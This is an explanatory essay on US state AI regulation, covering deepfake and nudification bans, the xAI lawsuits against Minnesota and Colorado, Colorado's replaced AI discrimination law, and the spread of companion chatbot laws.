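A small change in a duty can change the legal test, as variations on AB 2013's provision about personal information show. The first row below is the actual law, and the others are hypothetical.

| What the developer must publish | What it has to express | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its training data include personal information | A fact about its product | Zauderer |
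| The name of every person whose information is in the data | Facts, at enormous cost | Zauderer, which the duty would probably fail |
| Whether its use of personal information is fair | Its opinion on a disputed question | Strict scrutiny |
| A state-written notice that AI training threatens privacy | The state's message | Strict scrutiny, or intermediate if the notice counts as commercial |

Courts would probably apply only the lenient Zauderer test to California's yes-or-no question, because a developer can answer it by checking its records, without taking a position on privacy.

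A developer required to say whether its use of the data is fair must decide what fairness requires and defend that view in public. A factual yes-or-no question would give customers useful information without forcing the developer to judge itself. Under strict scrutiny, that less restrictive option would count against the state. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about AB 587.

Courts might apply a stricter test even to AB 2013's factual disclosures in some cases, because the law also covers systems that developers give away, and a researcher who releases a free model may not be engaged in commerce. The distinction between fact and opinion also matters for frontier developers. A requirement to publish an existing safety framework is easier to defend as factual than a requirement to declare a model's risks acceptable.

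## Bans on deepfakes and nudification tools

A deepfake is a realistic but false picture, video or recording of a real person, usually made with AI. States have passed two main kinds of law against them, one covering elections and the other sexual images. Federal judges have ruled against election laws in California and Montana. Nearly every state now has a law on sexual deepfakes, and courts have ruled against few of them. In 2026, Minnesota went further and banned the tools that make fake nudes.

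### Election laws and the move to labels

Texas and California passed the first state laws on election deepfakes in 2019. Texas made it a crime to create a deceptive video and publish it shortly before an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result. California's AB 730 let candidates sue over deepfakes but exempted satire and any fake labeled as manipulated. By the end of 2025, at least 28 states had such laws.

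| Law | Who is liable | Period before an election | Does a label help? | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 751 (2019) | Whoever makes and publishes the video | 30 days | No | No exception, but the maker must intend to deceive |
| California AB 730 (2019) | Whoever distributes it | 60 days | Yes | Exempt |
| Minnesota (2023) | Whoever shares it | 90 days, extended in 2024 | Not expressly | No exception, but the fake must be believable |
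| California AB 2839 (2024) | Whoever distributes it | 120 days | Only for satire | Exempt if labeled |
| California AB 2655 (2024) | Large platforms | 120 days | Platforms must label some fakes and remove others | Exempt |

Most states that legislated later followed California's 2019 law in allowing deepfakes that carry a label. Washington and Michigan did so in 2023, and Florida and Wisconsin in early 2024, months before a judge first blocked one of these laws, so court rulings can't explain how the pattern began. The rulings may have given later legislators another reason to prefer labels. But labels were already the usual approach, so a labeling provision in a 2025 law is not evidence that its drafters had studied the cases.

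### California's two defeats

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a campaign ad that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He labeled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was one. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says on its *Kohls v. Ellison* page that Governor Gavin Newsom called Musk's post misleading and signed a bill to outlaw such videos. Kohls sued over two California laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655, and X later joined the challenge.

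Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled the following August that it violated the First Amendment. He applied strict scrutiny because the law was content based, covering deceptive material about candidates and elections. The First Amendment protects much false political speech, and California had less restrictive options, such as relying on defamation law or on candidates' public responses to the fakes. The label required for satire was also a problem because it had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, and Kohls showed that it would fill his whole screen.

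AB 2655 required platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. The challengers made free speech arguments against this law too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, but Mendez relied on Section 230 instead. "They don't have anything to do with these videos," he said of the platforms, according to Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

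Another state could try to avoid AB 2839's problems with a narrower law, perhaps one limited to fakes that mislead people about when or where to vote. Redrafting AB 2655's removal requirement would not stop Section 230 from preempting it.

Allowing labeled deepfakes may not be enough to save a law either. Montana's 2025 law permits election deepfakes that carry a disclosure. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the law, Hansen reported in the Daily Montanan article *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

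### Minnesota's election law

Minnesota's law is harsher than California's. Someone who shares a deepfake to influence an election can face criminal charges, and a state or local candidate who does so must give up the nomination or office. Even so, the law has stayed in force because its challengers have lost on procedural grounds.

Kohls sued over this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had reshared Musk's post. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, ruled against both in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. The law covers only fakes "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" them. It doesn't mention labels, but the court held that it didn't apply to Kohls because he labels his videos as parody, and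 that he had no standing to sue.

Franson did have standing, because she had shared the video without a label. But the court held that her sixteen-month delay in suing over a law she had voted for justified denying an injunction. Her lawyers said they wanted guidance on the constitutional questions. The judges replied that their court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it doesn't need to decide. In March, the plaintiffs asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case.

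In the trial court, one of the state's expert witnesses, a professor, submitted a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes that cited a journal article ChatGPT had invented. The judge excluded the declaration.

X brought a separate case and has also had trouble showing that the law affects it. In July 2025, a judge put X's constitutional claims on hold during the Kohls appeal but let its Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). She rejected that claim in December because X lacked standing (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). The law punishes people who knowingly share deepfakes, and X had not shown that it was likely to do so (FindLaw). X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state again asked the judge to dismiss the case (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing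 To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's election law violates the First Amendment, so its survival so far doesn't show that a similar law in another state would be upheld.

### Why sexual deepfakes are easier to ban

In 2019, Virginia made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes by extending its law on "revenge porn," meaning intimate images shared without consent. California passed a law the same year that let victims sue. Many other states also amended existing laws on revenge porn or child sexual abuse images. Amending existing laws probably helped the policy spread, since legislators could add a few words to a law that courts had already accepted.

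The First Amendment does not protect obscenity or sexual images of real children. Fake sexual images of real children are a closer question, but in United States v. Anderson (2014) the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for one even under strict scrutiny. For images of adults, Minnesota relies on State v. Casillas (2020), in which the state's highest court treated revenge porn as protected speech but upheld the law against it under strict scrutiny, because the law served a compelling interest in privacy and was narrow enough. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) overstates that ruling when it cites Casillas as showing that such images are "constitutionally unprotected."

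The less restrictive options that led a court to strike down AB 2839 work badly for sexual images. A candidate can tell voters that a video is fake, and a label can stop it from deceiving them. But a label does little for a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her, because the image can humiliate her even if nobody believes it is real.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 also requires platforms to remove these intimate images at the request of the person shown, according to the Congressional Research Service. This duty resembles the one in California's AB 2655, but only Congress can make exceptions to Section 230.

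### What Minnesota's HF 1606 bans

Most of these laws punish people for sharing an image. In Minnesota, one man used AI to make sexual images of more than 80 women he knew, in one case from a family photo on a private Facebook account. Three of the women testified for HF 1606 in February 2026. One of them, Molly Kelley, later told FOX 9 that existing laws did not solve the problem because "the harm here is at creation" (*Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*).

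HF 1606 therefore regulates the companies that supply the tools. It forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting people use it to "nudify" an image. Nudifying means showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original image did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the individual depicted. This test is worded much like the one in the state's election law. The ban does not cover images that take a human creator substantial skill to make, such as those carefully edited in Photoshop.

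The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows such use, according to Kosseff (2026) in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*. Victims can also sue. A company is liable even if the person pictured consented, and even if the company didn't know about the image or tried to prevent it, as Kosseff explained on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). Legislators voted 197 to 1 for the bill.

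### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Its chatbot Grok includes an image tool, Grok Imagine. By one estimate, the tool produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI says its rules already forbid users to undress real people and that it has suspended 50,000 accounts this year. It argues that HF 1606 is content based and covers too much lawful speech.

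Minnesota responds that it is regulating a tool, not speech. It compares HF 1606 to the federal ban on devices that break copy protection, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2024. Under that ban, a teacher can't use such a device to copy a film clip but can still play the DVD in class. The comparison helps the state, but HF 1606 forbids uses based on what the resulting picture shows. A judge could treat that as content based, much as an Arkansas judge did with a platform design law that depended on harms linked to particular content.

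The state's brief shows how much the law covers. In it, the state accepts that an AI image putting a fully dressed person in a Speedo would count as nudification. On consent, the state says adults who want nude pictures of themselves can take real ones. It also says the law fully exempts parody because a parody isn't believable. Yet when xAI gives the example of a satirical picture of a shirtless politician, the state suggests making it without an automatic tool, which would be unnecessary if the law exempted the picture.

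Liability without knowledge may be the law's weakest point. In Smith v. California (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books they hadn't read, because a cautious bookseller would stock only what he had inspected. An AI company facing the same risk might block medical drawings or swimwear along with fake nudes. Minnesota replies that xAI knows how to find illegal images because it made 70,000 reports to a national center for exploited children in 2026, but a company that can detect some images may not be able to prevent all of them.

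xAI has a serious problem of its own, because it brought a facial challenge, which *Moody* made harder to win, and the law's valid applications include blocking sexual images of children. Minnesota points out that xAI has counted the abuse on its service but given no figures for the lawful pictures that the ban would stop. The state also says xAI can't speak for its users, since it bans and even sues those who make such images. Two Sixth Circuit judges saw a similar conflict of interest in the Ohio parental consent case.

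The Justice Department filed a statement in August as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. The department argued that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*). But it took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

### Two orders that settle little

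Judge Donovan Frank refused on September 4 to block HF 1606. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and Frank wrote that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also thought the public interest strongly favored the state. Companies challenging Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, passed in the same session, had sued by early June and got a ruling before that law took effect.

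Even in free speech cases, the Eighth Circuit requires separate proof of irreparable harm, so a judge there can deny an injunction without considering whether the law is valid. Frank did not discuss xAI's chance of winning, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes. He called the constitutional issues complex and said they "deserve, and will receive, full consideration," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban*. His main reason for denying the injunction was specific to xAI and would not help a state if a company challenged its law promptly.

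xAI appealed the same day. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported. Judges usually consider the likely winner before granting this kind of order, so it may be a bad sign for Minnesota. But they may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay. xAI had asked the trial court for protection only for itself, so the makers of other nudification apps may still have to comply.

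Kosseff thinks the appeal could settle what an AI company must know before a state can hold it liable. It could also end without answering that question, since the Eighth Circuit decided the election deepfake appeal on standing and delay alone.

No other state appears to have enacted a copy of HF 1606, but this is weak evidence about whether the lawsuit has deterred anyone, because most legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions before xAI sued. Legislators who consider similar bills in 2027 could make them easier to defend by adding an exception for consent and protecting companies that take reasonable precautions. They can also consider that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before Frank ruled, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, though FOX 9 found that some other apps were still making explicit images.

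## Colorado's law on AI discrimination

In May 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Legislators in other states introduced similar bills, with little success. Colorado postponed its own law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. xAI had sued five weeks earlier, but the lawsuit may not have been the cause, because no court had ruled on the law and the governor had been asking for changes since the day he signed it.

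### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a person's access to education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or the cost of these.

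The law aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, a company could be responsible for discrimination it did not intend. The definition excluded using AI to widen an applicant pool to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

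The law required developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, which use high-risk ones, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of discrimination. Developers had to give their customers documents about a system's training data, limits and bias tests. They also had to publish a summary of how they managed the risks, and to notify the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably discriminated.

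A deployer had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment of each system at least once a year. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data and outputs, its risk of discrimination, and what the company had done about that risk. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip both the program and the assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. A company that met all its specific duties was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

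### How the template spread

The text of Colorado's law came from the multistate group of legislators that shared drafts of AI bills. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut helped lead the group, and Colorado's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, took part in it. Maroney's 2024 bill, SB 2, had the same structure, with a duty of reasonable care, separate obligations for developers and deployers, and impact assessments. It passed the Connecticut Senate but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto. Colorado's legislature moved faster, passing Rodriguez's bill on May 8 after he introduced it on April 10, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

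Virginia's legislature passed a narrower version of Colorado's law in early 2025, covering AI only when it was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March and said it would hold back the state's AI industry. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced a bill much like Colorado's and then replaced it with a far narrower one. The version that became law in June 2025 forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent, and companies don't have to do impact assessments. A second Connecticut bill, which Lamont also opposed, failed the same year.

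Governors and the bills' own sponsors stopped the template from spreading before anyone had sued over Colorado's law. Party differences explain little of this, since the governors of Connecticut and Colorado were Democrats with Democratic legislatures.

### Colorado's second thoughts

Governor Jared Polis urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. In his signing statement, he objected that discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent." xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) later quoted him and other Colorado officials at length.

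A month later, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser said they hoped to prompt a national framework and did not intend to create "one of 50 distinct regulatory frameworks." So the officials behind the country's best-known state AI law were not encouraging other states to write their own.

Business groups opposed the bill before Polis signed it and continued to oppose it afterward. In December 2024, BSA, a software trade association, produced a marked-up version of the act that reworded the definition of a high-risk system (BSA, 2024). Technology companies also warned that the law would drive businesses out of Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026).

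In May 2025, Polis, Weiser and several other leading Democrats asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. In August, Weiser called the law "really problematic," and Polis summoned a special session. One bill there would have replaced most of the law with lighter transparency rules, but legislators only delayed it, from February to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a working group, which published a draft on March 17, 2026, that removed the duty to prevent discrimination and required less disclosure from developers.

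### xAI's claims and the possible replies

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. It said the law covered its model, Grok, because businesses can use Grok to screen resumes or process mortgage documents. NetChoice, which was not a party, praised the suit.

xAI's main argument is that building a model involves expressive choices, much like the feeds in *Moody*. It says it would have to retrain Grok or change its answers to avoid discriminatory results. In its view, the law was content based because it applied only to outputs on certain subjects, such as hiring, and it favored one viewpoint because it allowed outputs that increased diversity.

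Colorado could answer that the law regulated how businesses treat people, which is conduct. An employer that turns away older applicants can't defend itself by calling the rejection letters speech. This argument is stronger against an employer than against xAI, which makes no hiring decisions for its customers and would have had to predict how they might use Grok's answers. The law also included a clause saying that it imposed no obligation that would infringe free speech, but such a general clause rarely saves a provision that does restrict speech.

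xAI's complaint attacks the required disclosures separately, citing the rulings against California's content reports and Colorado's own social media warnings. It says developers would have had to apply the state's disputed definition of discrimination to their own products. Colorado could compare the documents to a product manual written for business customers. That comparison suits a list of training data or a record of the tests a developer ran. It suits a forecast of "reasonably foreseeable" discrimination much less, because the forecast is partly an opinion.

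The vagueness claim looks weaker. xAI says the law did not adequately define "high-risk," "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination," which left the attorney general to decide what they meant. But the law defined the first two at length, and courts apply the standard of reasonable care in ordinary negligence cases. "Historical discrimination" was undefined, but it appeared only in the exception for diversity efforts.

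xAI's Commerce Clause claim concerns geography. The law protected Colorado residents wherever they were, and xAI is a Nevada company based in California with no offices in Colorado. Colorado could point out that the law applied only to companies doing business in the state. It could also cite National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. xAI argues that *Ross* still forbids a state to regulate out-of-state transactions directly.

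The last claim is that the diversity exception violated equal protection by approving discrimination in favor of some groups. On April 24, the Justice Department joined the case with its own equal protection claim, and the court allowed it to intervene, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Colorado could reply that the exception covered only widening a pool of applicants. Under that reading, an employer could use AI to show a job advertisement to more women, but not to favor women when choosing whom to hire.

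No judge has decided any of these points. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser asked the court to suspend the deadlines and cancel a hearing because the legislature might change the law. A magistrate judge agreed on April 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

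### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The Trump administration had already made Colorado's law its main example of bad state AI regulation. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 warned that SB 24-205 might make AI models "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force that would challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Weiser said he would challenge the order if the government withheld money because of SB 24-205, even though he also wanted the law changed.

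An executive order can't preempt a state law on its own, so the administration needed the courts, conditions on federal money or an act of Congress. Congress had been its first choice, but the Senate dropped the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and a later effort to put similar language in the annual defense bill failed in December 2025, days before Trump signed the order. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that again called for uniform national rules, but Congress has not enacted such rules.

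Bloomberg Government reported that the intervention in Colorado was the administration's first move in court against a state AI law. The Justice Department later also supported xAI in Minnesota. Federal criticism of Colorado's law continued after its repeal. In July 2026, two months after Polis signed the repeal, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a federal proposal that still cited the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

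### The replacement

Legislators introduced the new bill on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It mostly requires notices and grants rights to people who get an unfavorable decision.

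| | SB 24-205 (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination laws apply |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Training data, limits, uses, tests for bias and steps to reduce it | Training data, limits, uses and instructions for human review |
| Public statement on managing risks | Required | Not required |
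| Risk program and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Given directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, data used, correction, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days; on request, details of the data, correction, and human review if commercially reasonable |
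| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Not required |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | Required unless obvious | Not required |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defense for companies that found and fixed violations and followed a recognized risk framework | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |

Suppose a Denver retailer with 200 employees buys software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and interviews only those who score at least 60. The software deducts points for gaps between jobs. A 52-year-old applicant scores 55, partly because a database wrongly shows that she was out of work for two years.

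Under the 2024 law, the retailer would have had to assess the software when it began using it, and record whether deducting points for gaps was likely to disadvantage women who had taken time off to raise children. It would have had to tell applicants about the software in advance. After rejecting this applicant, it would have had to give her the main reasons and the sources of its data, and let her correct the error and appeal to a person. If the retailer later found that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

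Under the new law, the retailer at first needs only a clear notice on the application page. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain what part the score played. She can then ask for the name of the software and the kinds of data it used, correct the error, and request a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the score, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply defer to the software. However, the retailer can refuse the review if it would not be commercially reasonable.

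The new law might help this applicant about as much as the old one, because it lets her fix the mistake. It is worse at exposing a pattern of discrimination, since she can't see other applicants' scores and the retailer never has to check for one. She could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. A court would then divide the fault between the retailer and the software's developer, and their contract could not make either one pay for the other's discrimination.

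The replacement also covers fewer uses of AI. xAI objected in its complaint that the 2024 law covered routine work such as summarizing an applicant's writing samples. SB 26-189 excludes tools that only summarize information for a person to review, provided they don't score, rank or recommend anyone.

### Did the lawsuit kill the 2024 law?

The strongest evidence against this idea is the working group's draft, which dropped the duty to prevent discrimination three weeks before xAI sued. The failed bill from the 2025 special session had taken a similar approach. Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement.

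Legislators may have hurried because the old law was due to take effect on June 30 and their session ended in mid-May, which left them only a few weeks to change it. The agreed stay made the change less urgent, since from April 27 Weiser couldn't enforce the old law, but legislators still replaced it.

The lawsuit may still have helped bring about the new law. By April 9, no legislator had introduced the working group's draft, and the previous August the legislature had failed to agree on a replacement. The suit gave supporters of the 2024 law a reason to compromise, since they now risked losing all of it in court. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the suit among the pressures for revision, along with opposition from industry. The removal of the diversity exception, which xAI and the Justice Department had both attacked, doesn't show that legislators were responding to the complaint, because the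 exception had no purpose once they removed the duty to prevent discrimination.

Timing also weakens federal pressure as an explanation for the repeal. Trump's order came before the working group's draft and may have influenced it, but Colorado had already delayed the law and nearly rewritten it by then. Industry opposed the law from the beginning and had an ally in Polis, who could summon legislators and veto their bills. Together they best explain the repeal. They did not get everything businesses might have wanted, though, because the new law still requires explanations and human review.

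The lawsuit's clearest effect was a pause in enforcement, which xAI obtained without a ruling on the merits. The pause covers both the old law and the new one.

### The new rules and possible copies

Weiser must adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision and how human review works. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the state had scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for October 26 and that enforcement was still suspended. If the suspension lasts, nobody will be able to enforce the law when it takes effect, because private citizens can't sue under it. Even without the suspension, enforcement may be modest, because the legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

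xAI has a weaker case against the new law. Its viewpoint and equal protection claims depended on a definition of discrimination that no longer exists. The new law also excludes chatbots that companies don't market for consequential decisions, if their terms of use forbid that purpose. xAI's consumer terms already forbid it, although its terms for business customers don't do so expressly. Some objections remain. Developers must still describe "known harmful or inappropriate uses," which may require an opinion. The Commerce Clause claim also survives, since the law now protects people outside Colorado who apply for something in the state, as well as Colorado residents.

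No other state appears to have copied SB 26-189 so far, but most legislatures had finished or nearly finished their 2026 sessions when Polis signed it. In May, Morrison Foerster (2026) thought it was too early to know whether Colorado's approach would prevail. Connecticut, where the original template began, now has its own AI law. One provision, in force since October, requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in large layoffs, Mills reported.

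Any copies of Colorado's new law will be hard to trace because it resembles California's privacy regulations, which also use the term "automated decision-making technology." Both require advance notice. According to Morrison Foerster, California lets people opt out before a decision, while Colorado gives them rights after an adverse one. A bill in another state that gives people rights only after an adverse decision would be better evidence of borrowing from Colorado than one that only requires notice.

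## Companion chatbot laws

A companion chatbot is an AI system made or marketed for ongoing, human-like social conversation. Apps such as Replika let people create an artificial friend or romantic partner, and some people use ChatGPT similarly. New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots in May 2025, and California followed in October. By June 2026, nine more states had passed one, while almost no state had copied Colorado's law on AI discrimination. No company appears to have sued over a companion chatbot law.

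### The first two laws

New York's law applies to "AI companions," which are systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship. To be covered, a system must also remember earlier conversations, ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions," and keep up a dialogue about personal matters, according to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025).

The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and then refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law has no separate rules for minors.

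California's SB 243 defines companion chatbots more broadly than New York's law does. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs." A general assistant can do that even if nobody designed it as a companion. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for research or efficiency, so the maker of a general assistant has a better argument for exemption there.

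SB 243 requires a notice that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The operator must publish its protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, it must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* described SB 243 as the first of these laws with protections tailored to minors.

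Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. If a company failed to remind 10,000 minors and each could show an injury, it would owe at least $10 million.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. One would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, according to a California Legislature analysis. Another required independent audits. TechNet, a technology trade association, says legislators removed the audit requirement after hearing from the industry, so lobbying weakened this template before anyone could challenge it in court.

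### Why Newsom vetoed AB 1064

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit conversation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill might lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors."

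The phrase "foreseeably capable" explains his concern. A developer can make harmful answers rare but can't rule them out, so a cautious company might exclude all minors. SB 243 requires protocols and reasonable measures, which a company can have in place even if its chatbot sometimes gives a harmful answer. The passages the committee quotes from the veto message don't mention the First Amendment or any court ruling.

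Newsom promised to work on another bill. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, but they put it on hold after other child safety groups objected that it had loopholes and weak enforcement. Legislators used the measure's framework for SB 1119, which OpenAI supported and Newsom signed in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), it also requires risk assessments and independent audits. Legislators had dropped audits from SB 243 a year earlier.

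### The 2026 wave

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, named eleven states with broadly similar laws by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) sorts them by how often a chatbot must remind users that it is AI:

| Reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
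| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

All eleven states use the three-hour interval that New York chose first. This is good evidence of copying, because legislators could as easily have chosen two hours or four.

The definitions also suggest that states borrowed from one another. Several states adopted New York's condition that the chatbot ask unprompted emotional questions. Washington started from California's definition, and Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) quotes the same opening phrase, "artificial intelligence system with a natural language interface." Intelligibberish's *78 AI Chatbot Bills in 27 States* (2026) reports that Oregon's bill also repeated California's $1,000 in damages and its annual report on crisis referrals. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that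 Idaho closely followed Nebraska.

All the laws require a crisis protocol. Connecticut and Rhode Island added threats to other people, and Georgia and Washington added eating disorders. Washington also restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors, which include building romantic bonds and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. States differ on age checks. Some require companies to verify or estimate ages, others apply the rules for minors when a company knows or should know a user's age, and a few protect all users so that companies don't have to check ages.

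Both parties have supported these laws, although Arizona's governor vetoed one such bill in June. They faced less federal pressure than Colorado's discrimination law. The White House said it wouldn't target state laws that protect children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Critics still see a costly patchwork of state laws. In *AI Policy Contagion*, the free-market think tank R Street objects that mandatory notices could interrupt people who use AI to help them hear or think.

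### How a vetoed bill reached New York

A bill can become a template even if it fails. New York's second law, S9051, builds on the language of California's failed AB 1064, according to California's Assembly committee. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed S9051 with Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Two advocacy groups then asked California to add parts of S9051 to SB 1119, and the committee suggested that SB 1119's author consider aligning the two bills.

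The New York Assembly passed S9051 unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that companies may not offer twelve categories of "unsafe" features to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked.

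The version that Gonzalez introduced in January, *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" when talking to a minor. It would also have barred companies from offering children "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions," a phrase taken from the 2025 law's definition of a companion.

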